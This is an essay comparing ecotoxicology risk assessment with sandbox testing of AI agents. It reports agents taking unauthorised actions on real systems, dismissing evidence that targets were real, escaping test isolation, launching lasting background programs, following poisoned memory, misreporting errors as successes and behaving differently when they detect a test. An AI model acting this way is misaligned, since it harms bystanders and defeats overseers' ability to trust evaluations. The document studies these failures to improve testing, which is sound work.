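Pesticides can also build up in soil with repeated use. Suppose a farmer applies one unit of pesticide to a field each year and 40% of whatever is in the soil remains a year later. The soil contains 1 unit after the first spraying, 1.4 after the second and 1.56 after the third, and the amount eventually levels off at about 1.67. Schäfer and colleagues argue that EU assessments take too little account of this kind of build-up. They also say that several pesticides together may overwhelm the soil microbes that break them down, so a mixture could last longer than its ingredients do when tested separately.

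Agents can also leave lasting changes. In one example from the live trial, a researcher asked Ash to update a file with the time of its last check and to watch whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. A benchmark that deletes its virtual machine after each task would also delete such programs before they could cause trouble.

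Memory can carry a change into later sessions. Another researcher persuaded Ash to save a link to a set of rules that the researcher could still edit. After the researcher changed the rules, Ash removed people from the chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down. This was a deliberate attack, so it counts as misuse, but an innocent mistake saved in memory could persist in the same way.

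*Always-On Agents* also cites an eight-week study of a system in everyday use. Some of its failures were silent, including cases where the model described an error as a success. Checks could stop known failures from returning but could not predict new ones.

### When other species, agents or people reduce the harm

Interactions can also reduce harm. *Community ecotoxicology* describes an experiment that added an insecticide, a herbicide and fertiliser to small outdoor ponds at realistic concentrations. Some mixtures of two reduced one mayfly species to 3.6% of its numbers in untreated ponds. With all three, its numbers did not differ from those in untreated ponds. Concentration addition predicted the effects of the pairs but not the effect of all three together.

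Food can make a similar difference. Schäfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which neonicotinoid insecticides reduced the development of wild bees by 69% in enclosures planted only with oilseed rape. In enclosures with varied wild plants, the extra flowers offset the loss. On real farms this protection seems weaker, since a study of 681 fields found that natural habitat didn't fully make up for the bees lost to pesticides. In the mosquito experiment, surplus larvae that would otherwise have starved probably replaced those the insecticide killed, although the number of emerging adults still fell.

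Agents sometimes protected each other in the live trial. When a researcher asked two of them, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. When the agents later shared summaries of their work, Doug warned that the request looked like an attempt to manipulate them, and Mira agreed to refuse such requests in future. An isolated test of Mira would have recorded the mistake but missed Doug's warning and the agreement that followed.

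People can help as well. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran 1,840 simulated conversations between agents and users in *HAICOSYSTEM* and found that well-meaning users often supplied information that helped agents avoid harm. But another language model played the users, and real users may be less attentive. In the live trial, Ash's owner repaired its email and stopped another researcher from pressuring it to leave the chat server.

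Adding more agents is not enough. In Shen and colleagues' software tasks, reviewers often only ran the existing tests before approving the work. Srinivasan and colleagues tried several kinds of peer review, including reviews focused on safety, and none reliably closed the gap. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

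Reviewers help most when they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of problems, both will miss only 1% when their misses are independent, but 10% when they miss the same ones. Identical models working as a team are more likely to share weaknesses than the different species in a pond are.

### Which counterparts have evidence

| Counterpart for agents | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Changes that pass through records, machines or people | Observed in a live trial and on DeepSeek's shared infrastructure, but without a rate |
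| Several agents at work on one system | Controlled experiments for teams, with large gaps for some models and tasks and none for others; only anecdotes for agents with different owners |
| Outages, stale records and hurried users | Mostly proposed, with one uncontrolled example of urgency |
| Memory and lasting changes | Observed in a live trial and in a system in everyday use, but without a comparison to short tests |
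| Protection by other agents or people | Observed in single cases and simulations; peer review failed in the team experiments |

The team experiments are the best evidence so far that conditions missing from a sandbox change what agents do. Those experiments took place in closed environments, so evaluators could add other agents to a sandbox, and probably stale records and longer runs too, without putting real users at risk.

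## When the system under test can tell a test from real use

Adding other agents or stale records makes a sandbox more like the field, but the results predict what the agent will do there only if it would act the same way in both. Toxicologists don't have to worry that a drug will react to being tested. Diclofenac damages a vulture's kidneys whether or not anyone is recording the result. But a language model might act differently if the wording of a task or the look of the files suggests that it is a test.

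The comparison with chemicals is weakest here, because a chemical cannot detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

### Three meanings of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The term doesn't imply consciousness, and researchers use it for three different things:

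- The model can classify a transcript as a test or as real use when a researcher asks.
- The model mentions that it may be in a test when nobody has asked.
- The model behaves differently because it has recognised a test.

Only a change in behaviour makes a test result misleading. Suppose an agent takes its situation for a test in a share *p* of runs. It does harm in a share *h*ₜ of those runs and a share *h*ᵣ of the others:

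overall rate of harm = *p* · *h*ₜ + (1 − *p*) · *h*ᵣ

Let *p* be 95% in the sandbox and 5% in real use. (In OpenAI's research, models almost always classed conventional evaluations as tests, and classed real traffic as tests about 5% of the time.) If the agent does harm in 1% of the runs it takes for tests (*h*ₜ) and 10% of the others (*h*ᵣ), the harm rate is 1.45% in the sandbox and 9.55% in real use. If the agent is instead more careless when it thinks it is being tested, with the 1% and 10% reversed, the rate is 9.55% in the sandbox and 1.45% in real use. If *h*ₜ and *h*ᵣ are equal, the agent's ability to spot a test doesn't affect either rate.

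### Recognising a test when asked

Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell a test from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's team tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Each model's score, the AUROC, is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts.

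Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer material and 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. The scores partly reflect writing style. Every model tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, regardless of who asked the questions. Li and colleagues state that they measured only whether models can recognise a test, not whether they act on that recognition.

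The UK's AISI has shown that making a test more realistic can make it much harder for models to recognize. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a close imitation of the coding tool Claude Code and ran ordinary coding tasks in the imitation. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one from the imitation and one from the institute's real use of the tool, and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

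The same models could still recognise scenarios that gave an agent the chance to sabotage AI safety research, and their explanations often mentioned that the work was sensitive and high-stakes. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that awareness in open models depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the setting was. More realistic files and tools may therefore help little when the task is unusual. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if real use includes equally unusual tasks, because the agent would then be suspicious there too.

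### Mentioning a test unprompted

Souly and colleagues also counted how often models, on their own, raised the possibility that they were being tested, even hypothetically. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before answering, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

A low count can be misleading, as a later AISI comparison shows. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, give the figures:

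| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

A tester who only searched the transcripts for mentions of tests would have concluded that the newer model was much less aware of them. Frequent mentions are also a problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often.

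Researchers have tried to detect test awareness from a model's internal activity instead. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues studied 15 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* and found that the internal signal separating tests from real use followed a regular mathematical relationship with model size. Heidari and colleagues found such a signal in all six open models they studied, but it hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. The correlation never reached 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement.

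Such readings are hard to check because there is no independent record of what the model recognised. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one by training a model to add the sign § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of internal measurement they tried reliably predicted when the sign would appear. This result may not apply to agents, since the trained model almost never produced the sign on agent tasks, even when the researchers told it that it was being evaluated.

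### Whether behaviour changes

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change how much a situation seems like a test without changing the task. *Value Leakage (2026)* measured how much models' own values biased their answers. Adding a sentence that said the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models. But being told about a test is different from noticing one, and most of the models showed little sign of noticing without the added sentence.

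Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, altered three open models internally to make them more or less likely to reason about being in a test, then asked them to take harmful actions in realistic settings. Lowering awareness raised Qwen3's compliance from 20% to 42%, so an ordinary test would have made that model look safer than it was. In QwQ, raising awareness increased compliance from 36% to 56%, apparently because the model was more willing to help when it treated the request as an exercise.

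A talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes a similar experiment from Anthropic's testing of Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed an internal feature linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This fits the idea that awareness of being tested had been restraining it, but the feature might also help the model notice dubious requests.

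Other results point to smaller effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models and found little change in the answers. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested? (2025)* found that exam-like wording made one open model reason longer but didn't consistently make it more accurate.

Removing a model's remarks about being tested may not remove its awareness of the test, however. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to write code in a particular style more often during tests. After the researchers eliminated every detected mention of testing, the models still used the style more often in tests, by 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. Because these models were deliberately trained to behave differently,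 the experiment shows that behaviour can change without any mention of a test, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

These experiments show that some models can behave differently, in either direction, when conditions look like a test. None of the experiments counted side effects. It remains unknown whether an agent that recognises a test without being told makes fewer unauthorised changes to other people's records.

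### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer precedent than any chemical. US regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a fixed schedule of speeds. According to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, software in the cars detected the test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The cars ran their emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road.

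The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in normal driving. The council expected the American cars to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014).

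The engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on five Californian routes covering motorways, city streets and hills. They also drove one car from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, had met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides of 0.043 grams per kilometre in the standard laboratory test. On the five routes, the Jetta emitted 15–35 times the limit and the Passat 5–20 times.

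Real driving is harder on an engine than the laboratory schedule, so hills and traffic could have explained some of the difference. But the third car, a BMW X5, generally stayed within the limit on every route except the hilly one.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators retested the updated cars and still found high emissions. When they ran a laboratory test that departed from the standard schedule, emissions rose during the run. Volkswagen admitted to the test-detecting software in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its next year's models. The EPA's notice covered about 482,000 cars.

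The West Virginia engineers found the gap by measuring the same cars in both settings, without knowing that the software existed. Evaluators could look for a gap in an agent's behaviour in the same way, without first settling how to measure awareness. This would be harder because an agent's side effects could appear in any record it can reach, whereas a car's emissions can be measured at the exhaust pipe for every kilometre driven.

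The cause might also be harder to prove in a language model. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the code that detected tests, and investigators could eventually examine it. A model could learn to act differently in tests without anyone intending it, and no single line of code would cause the behavior.

### When an agent takes real systems for a test

An agent can also make the opposite mistake. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth incident. In all four, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

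The models had plenty of evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from Claude Mythos 5's incident in isolation to separate copies of the model, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged such evidence at only about 1% of its steps, and it usually described what it found as part of an elaborate simulation. Another model identified its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. A third eventually concluded that its surroundings were real and stopped.

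In its July report, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in its September assessment because it had trusted the models' statements too much. When Anthropic replayed one decision with added signs that the target was real, Mythos 5 said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of replays.

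Training may have contributed. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, so a model that is unsure whether its surroundings are real may tend to assume they are simulated.

### Isolation can fail

The incidents undermine the assumption that a sandbox protects outsiders. A test can cause the side effects it is supposed to reveal, and configuration errors are only one way this can happen. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test in which the testers had deliberately given it access.

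Such failures can also go unnoticed. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company missed it in its first review, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. It identified the incident in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Testers who want to rely on isolation need to check the network itself and the records of each run, since the agent's instructions may be wrong about both.

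### Care for bystanders who may not exist

Anthropic's tests before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe, so it re-created the incidents in simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures don't estimate the risk in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke harm.

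In every harmful run, the model had stated that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but described the people or organisations it met as bots or actors. The re-creation was a simulation, so the models were right that nobody could be hurt.

Test results are hard to interpret when an agent can tell that it is being tested. An agent that destroys a fictional company's records may be indifferent to the people affected, or it may have correctly concluded that no real people are affected. Careful behaviour is just as ambiguous, because the agent may be careful only when it suspects it is being graded. Testers can observe how the agent treats people it believes are real only if it believes the people in the test are real.

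A sandbox can still show how readily an agent concludes that its actions affect no real people. Mythos 5 dismissed strong evidence that systems were real, and an agent that does so is dangerous even if it would never knowingly harm a stranger. Testers can vary that evidence in a simulation and record how much the agent needs before it stops.

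## Extrapolation factors

Testers who can't make a laboratory or a sandbox fully realistic can still allow for the difference. EU pesticide assessors, for example, divide laboratory results by a number that toxicologists call an extrapolation, assessment, safety, uncertainty or application factor.

### Where the factors came from

The earliest factors date from 1945, and some have changed little since, according to Chapman, Fairbrother and Brown's *A critical evaluation of safety (uncertainty) factors for ecological risk assessment* (1998). The best-known factor is 100. The encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* attributes it to Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, who proposed it in 1954 as a way to set safe daily intakes of food additives. If the highest daily dose that did animals no harm was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight,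 dividing by 100 would give a limit for people of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

*Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) describes the choice of 100 for the default factor as arbitrary. When an international expert committee endorsed it in 1957, the factor was supposed to cover differences between species, illness in the human population, errors in estimating what people eat, and the possibility that additives reinforce each other. Between the 1970s and early 1980s, toxicologists began to explain the 100 as two factors of 10, one for differences between animals and people and one for differences among people. The factor stayed at 100 even though this explanation no longer included an allowance for mixtures.

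Toxicologists later split each factor of 10 into two parts, one for how the body absorbs and breaks down a chemical and one for how strongly the tissues react. Martin and colleagues report that Andrew Renwick, who devised this split, fitted the parts to the existing total because he wanted a scheme that "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

EFSA's *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) keeps 100 as the default factor for human health but recommends that an international group re-examine its scientific basis. EFSA could not sensibly change the factor alone, because regulators worldwide use the same number.

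### Current EU factors for wildlife

The pesticide factors in the table come from the EU regulation in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex (2022). The factors for industrial chemicals in fresh water come from the European Chemicals Agency's guidance, *Dose [Concentration]-Response Regarding Environment*.

| Type of chemical | Evidence | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticide | Short-term tests on fish and *Daphnia* | 100 |
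| Pesticide | Long-term tests on fish and *Daphnia* | 10 |
| Pesticide | Growth of algae | 10 |
| Pesticide | Short-term tests on birds or earthworms | 10 |
| Pesticide | Long-term tests on birds or earthworms | 5 |
| Industrial | Short-term tests on fish, an invertebrate and algae | 1,000 |
| Industrial | One long-term result, for fish or *Daphnia* | 100 |
| Industrial | Long-term results from two levels of the food chain | 50 |
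| Industrial | Long-term results from three levels of the food chain | 10 |

According to ECHA, its factors allow for variation within and between laboratories, variation within and between species, the step from short-term to long-term effects, and the step from laboratory to field. ECHA doesn't say how much each contributes. If all four contributed equally to the factor of 1,000, each would account for a factor of about 5.6. With long-term results from three levels of the food chain, the remaining factor of 10 covers much less, because the tests already account for the step from short-term to long-term effects and some of the differences between species.

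The short-term factor is probably lower for pesticides than for industrial chemicals because it needn't cover long-term harm. In the EU scheme described in Pickford's *Data requirements for active substances and formulations and tier 1 effects assessment* (2013), presented for EFSA, manufacturers must also run long-term tests if a pesticide can reach surface water and does not break down almost at once. For the sea, assessors may divide by as much as 10,000 if they have only a few short-term results, according to EcoShape's *PEC PNEC approach* (2020). The sea contains whole groups of animals that don't live in fresh water, so sensitivities probably vary more there.

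Suppose a pesticide has an LC50 of 5 micrograms per litre for fish and a NOEC of 0.8 for the offspring of *Daphnia*:

short-term limit = 5 / 100 = 0.05

long-term limit = 0.8 / 10 = 0.08

Assessors first compare both limits with the highest concentration they expect in the water, so the lower limit, 0.05, decides the outcome. The regulation still allows a failing pesticide to be approved if a further assessment clearly establishes that it has no unacceptable impact under field conditions.

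An industrial chemical with the same LC50 and no long-term tests would get a limit of 5/1,000, or 0.005. If its manufacturer then ran long-term tests and the lowest NOEC was 0.8 however many it ran, the limit would rise to 0.008 with one result from the most sensitive group, 0.016 with two and 0.08 with three. The chemical would be no safer, but the assessors would know more about it, so the scheme rewards companies for testing.

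### Whether the numbers are more than conventions

Cairns complained in 1983 that application factors had no substantial scientific justification. Making them large enough to cover the worst case didn't solve the problem, because engineers had found such limits impossible or too expensive to meet. Chapman and colleagues recommended stating each factor as a range instead of a single number, and running experiments where possible instead of filling gaps with a default.

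Assessors don't always apply the factors consistently. *Uncertainty factors in screening ecological risk assessments* (Duke and Taggart, 2000) reviewed 29 assessments of risks to wildlife from contaminated sites in California. Among the 23 that used factors in the main risk calculation, the largest combined factor ranged from 10 to 3,000.

Outdoor experiments can test whether an extrapolation factor that began as a convention works. Pickford reports a comparison of limits from short-term tests with the concentrations at which researchers observed no effect on communities in mesocosms. When the limit came from *Daphnia* alone, dividing by 100 failed to protect the community in 14 of 38 cases. When it came from two invertebrate species, the same divisor failed in one of 30 insecticide cases. The two sets of cases differ, but because the divisor was the same, the improvement probably came mostly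 from testing a second species. Most of the failures with *Daphnia* alone involved neonicotinoids or insecticides that disrupt insect growth.

Some smaller factors were supported by data from the start. For human health, EFSA divides by 2 when it has a 90-day animal study but no lifetime study. Bennekou and colleagues cite an analysis of 289 pesticide evaluations in which the no-effect dose for rats was typically 2.5 times as high in the shorter study, and more than 5 times as high in a quarter of comparisons. Much of this gap came from the design of the studies, so it is weaker evidence for a factor above 2 than it seems. Rats eat less relative to their weight as they age, so the same feed gives them a smaller dose.

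### Whether multiplied factors protect too much

Multiplying factors of 10 that each cover a bad case assumes that all the bad cases happen at once. Suppose two unknowns each multiply a chemical's toxicity by some amount, which is 1 for a typical chemical and below 10 for 95% of chemicals. If the unknowns are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a combined factor of 26 covers 95% of chemicals, while multiplying the two factors of 10 to get 100 covers 99%.

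Martin and colleagues reject the premise, finding that the factors of 10 were meant to be adequate rather than worst cases, and that Renwick's own data could have justified a factor of 10 for just one of the four parts. They also point out that the results of such calculations depend on the distributions chosen. In the example above, if each multiple is typically 3 instead of 1, with the same relative spread, a factor of 100 covers only 89% of chemicals.

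Whether an extrapolation factor is large enough depends on how much protection people need. Martin and colleagues suggest that the generally accepted level is one extra case of harm in 100,000 to a million people, but no animal experiment can measure a risk that small.

### Several unknowns and one margin

When a single factor covers several unknowns, it doesn't show which of them has used up the margin. If a wild species is 50 times as sensitive as the laboratory fish, a factor of 100 leaves only a factor of 2 for heat, hunger and other pesticides. In the shrimp experiment, warm water and a fungicide together increased sensitivity up to fourfold.

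Toxicologists can partly answer this by replacing a default with data. In human health assessments, the default allows for the same dose exposing people to up to four times as much of a chemical as animals, because their bodies handle it differently. If measurements show no such difference for a particular chemical, the overall factor falls from 100 to 25. Assessors can also raise a factor based on what they know about a species. Bennekou and colleagues note that cats are poor at one of the reactions mammals use to get rid of foreign substances, so assessors may divide by a further 5 if the body relies on that reaction to clear a feed additive.

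Such adjustments don't help when nobody knows about the difference. Coho salmon are at least a hundred times as sensitive to the tyre chemical 6PPD-quinone as zebrafish, so a factor of 100 applied to a zebrafish test would at most have covered the difference between the two species, with no margin left for anything else. Even a factor of 1,000 would have been too small to protect coho if the test had used Chinook salmon.

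Using a factor of several thousand for every chemical would cover such cases, but it would also rule out many chemicals that do little harm. Chapman and colleagues consider that the precautionary principle amounts to requiring an infinitely large factor. Testing more species is usually better. If enough species are tested, ECHA allows assessors to fit a species sensitivity distribution and divide its result by only 1–5.

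How serious these failures are depends on what a pass means. According to Bascietto (1990), US EPA staff reviewing new industrial chemicals used assessment factors only to pick out chemicals that needed more ecological testing, and did not regard the resulting concentration as safe. EcoShape also warns that safety isn't guaranteed below the calculated level. For pesticides, however, EFSA's *Pesticides and aquatic organisms* describes an assumption that a threat "can effectively be ruled out" if the first tier indicates no risk. The coho example is a much stronger objection to using a factor to clear a chemical than to using one to decide what to test next.

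### Safety margins in AI policy

The EU has asked AI companies for safety margins but hasn't set their size. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers large-scale risks from the most advanced models, agree to include a "safety margin" when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

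The margin must be "appropriate" and allow for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment, safeguards may fail or be bypassed, and the assessment itself may be wrong. For the third, the code mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which an evaluator would need to know to calculate an extrapolation factor. Companies must give the EU's AI Office details of their margins and, with some exceptions, update the report on their most capable models at least every six months.

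Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also written their own safety frameworks (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The earliest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, committed the company to pause if its ability to build more powerful models outran its ability to make them safe. To pause in time, the company needed a warning before a model became dangerous, and early policies measured the margin between warning and danger in computing power.

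Suppose a model would become dangerous after training with 60 units of computing power and the warning test triggers at 10, a sixfold buffer. If the company repeats the test each time computing power grows fourfold, a model that passes just below 10 is next tested just below 40, which leaves time to stop. This buffer works only if danger depends mainly on computing power, but a model can also improve through better tools or training methods. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that its higher danger levels described systems nobody had yet built, so there were no past cases to show how big the buffer should be.

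Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, according to a copy of its update page on Longterm Wiki. The 2026 policy provides for Risk Reports, which the company aims to submit to independent reviewers. A written assessment can explain uncertainties that a single multiple would hide, but outsiders will find it harder to check afterwards unless the company commits to figures.

One proposal does specify a factor of 100. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Responsible Scaling* tentatively suggests that companies set the risk threshold for one of Anthropic's safety levels a hundred times lower than the threshold for the next. If the higher level began at an annual risk of 0.01%, the lower would begin at 0.0001%. Both figures refer to the risk before any safeguards. Toxicologists divide a measured dose, but nobody can measure an annual risk that small for a new model.

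These policies deal mainly with catastrophic risks. None contains a factor for ordinary side effects, such as a deleted file or an email to the wrong customer.

### How to estimate a factor for agents

An assessor divides a harmful concentration to find an acceptable one. An evaluator would more naturally multiply the rate of side effects in a test to predict the rate in use:

predicted rate in use = *k* × rate in the test

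The evaluator could estimate the factor *k* from past releases by dividing each release's rate observed in use by its rate in the test. The figures below are invented, and both rates are unauthorised changes per 10,000 tasks.

| Release | In the test | In use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| C | 5.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| D | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| E | 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

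The typical ratio (the geometric mean) is about 2.2. Using that as the factor would give too low a prediction about half the time. For a factor that should be high enough for the next release with 95% probability, the evaluator can take the natural logarithm of each ratio and calculate

*k* = exp(*m* + *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n*))

Here *m* is the average of the logarithms (0.77), *s* is their standard deviation (1.05), and *n* is the number of releases. The multiplier *t*, from a standard statistical table, is 2.13 for five releases. This makes *k* about 25, three times the highest ratio in the table, because five cases are weak evidence of how bad the next might be. With 20 releases and the same average and spread, *k* would be about 14. More data would justify a smaller factor, as they do for industrial chemicals.

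If the next release made 2 unauthorised changes per 10,000 tasks in the test, the evaluator would expect about 4 per 10,000 in use and plan for up to 50. Few developers have published paired rates from testing and use, although OpenAI has compared some of its forecasts with what happened after release.

### Conditions that agents may not meet

An extrapolation factor is better applied to the rate of unauthorised changes than to a task score, which is a poor guide to side effects. But that rate depends on the tasks. In SABench it was more than twice as high when the target was among closely linked records as when it stood largely on its own, so an evaluator would have to match the mix of tasks in real use. The rate also counts a misplaced comma the same as a deleted customer database. Separate factors for different kinds of task and harm would help, but each would be based on fewer cases.

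The relation between test results and field results must also stay reasonably stable. A pesticide molecule doesn't change, so ecologists can keep comparing its laboratory results with its effects in ponds year after year, but AI developers replace their models every few months. A company with three major releases a year would need almost seven years to collect 20 pairs of test and field results, and by then the oldest would describe models that nobody uses. Pooling pairs from several companies would be quicker, but it would work only if their models' behavior in the field differed from their test results in similar ways. The team experiments give little reason to expect that, since the effect of working in a team varied greatly even among Claude models.

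Evaluation awareness could change the ratio even if behaviour in use stays the same. In the earlier example of an agent that is more careful when it recognises a test, the agent recognised 95% of sandbox runs, and the rate of harm was 6.6 times as high in use as in the sandbox. Suppose its successor behaves identically but recognises only half of the sandbox runs. The ratio drops to 1.7, so an evaluator who kept the old factor would predict almost four times the actual harm. If the factor had instead been measured in a more realistic sandbox and applied to results from a less realistic one, the evaluator would predict too little harm.

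Finally, an extrapolation factor works only if the test and the field produce the same kinds of effects. If the sandbox has no email, the rate of damaging emails in the test is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. A closed test would have had no counterpart to the chain of events that followed Ash's email reset, so there would have been nothing to scale up.

An extrapolation factor for a chemical can protect against harms nobody thought to test for, because different kinds of harm usually depend on the same dose. A limit set at a hundredth of the deadly concentration may also prevent infertility, as long as infertility doesn't begin below that limit. TBT sterilised snails at such low concentrations that a limit set this way could easily have been too high. Multiplying an agent's predicted error rate doesn't by itself prevent any harm, because it changes only the forecast.

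To get similar protection, a developer would have to reduce something that many kinds of harm depend on, such as the agent's permissions. An agent that worked safely with 1,000 customer records in a test might start with access to ten real ones. That would limit the damage from unforeseen mistakes, provided they stayed within those ten records. But limiting permissions is a poor substitute for limiting a dose, because an agent can reveal a secret in a single email or erase a backup with a single command.

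A factor therefore looks most useful for frequent, countable side effects in a narrow setting, such as one company's office agent doing similar work before and after an update. Even there, it is safer to follow the US practice of using factors to choose what to test further. A high prediction would be a good reason to run a longer trial or restrict the agent's permissions, but a low one would be a weak reason to skip either.

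## What a small sample can say about rare harms

Statistical extrapolation takes into account how widely the test results vary, unlike a fixed extrapolation factor. The tester fits a curve to the results and extends it to cases too rare to appear in the test. Toxicologists do this with species, and AI researchers have begun to do it with the queries people send to language models. The simplest calculation is for a test that has found no harm, and it needs no curve.

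### No harm in *n* runs

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without harming anything. If it does harm in a share *p* of tasks and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%, and smaller when *p* is higher. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no more than about 0.3%. For *n* clean runs, the rule is:

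95% upper limit on the rate ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

A rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 harms in a million uses. The agent may be far safer than that, but the tester can't show it with only 1,000 clean runs. The tester would need three million clean runs to show with the same confidence that the agent does harm no more than once in a million tasks. One harm in *n* runs raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

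Toxicity tests are much smaller. If none of the seven fish in a tank dies, the concentration in that tank could still kill up to 35% of such fish. (For fewer than about 30 cases, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is better than 3/*n*.)

The runs also have to be independent. Running τ-bench's 50 airline tasks 20 times each gives 1,000 runs but only 50 different situations. If the agent nearly always handles a given task the same way, 1,000 runs without harm show only that it does harm in no more than about 6% of such situations.

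The most important assumption is that the test and real use have the same mix of conditions. Suppose 1% of real tasks involve email, the agent does harm in a tenth of those, and the sandbox has no email. After a million clean runs in the sandbox, the rule would give an upper limit of 3 harms per million tasks, but in real use the agent would do harm in 1,000 tasks per million.

Treating the limit as a forecast is also a mistake. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that a deliberately cautious limit may backfire when people use it in later calculations. For example, a company might have an old agent that did harm in 10 of 2,000 runs (0.5%) and a new one that did none in 100. The limit for the new agent is 3%. If the company took this as the expected rate, it would keep the old agent, even if everything else it knew suggested that the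 new one was safer.

Winkler and his co-authors recommend combining the result with other information. If earlier releases did harm in about one in 1,000 tasks, an evaluator might count that record as 1,000 extra runs with one harm. After 1,000 clean runs of the new release, the estimated rate would be one harm in 2,000 tasks, or 500 in a million. This works only if the new release resembles the earlier ones.

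### Fitting a curve to the tested species

The 3/*n* rule uses only the fact that no harm occurred. Toxicologists have more information, because they measure how much of a chemical it takes to harm each species they test.

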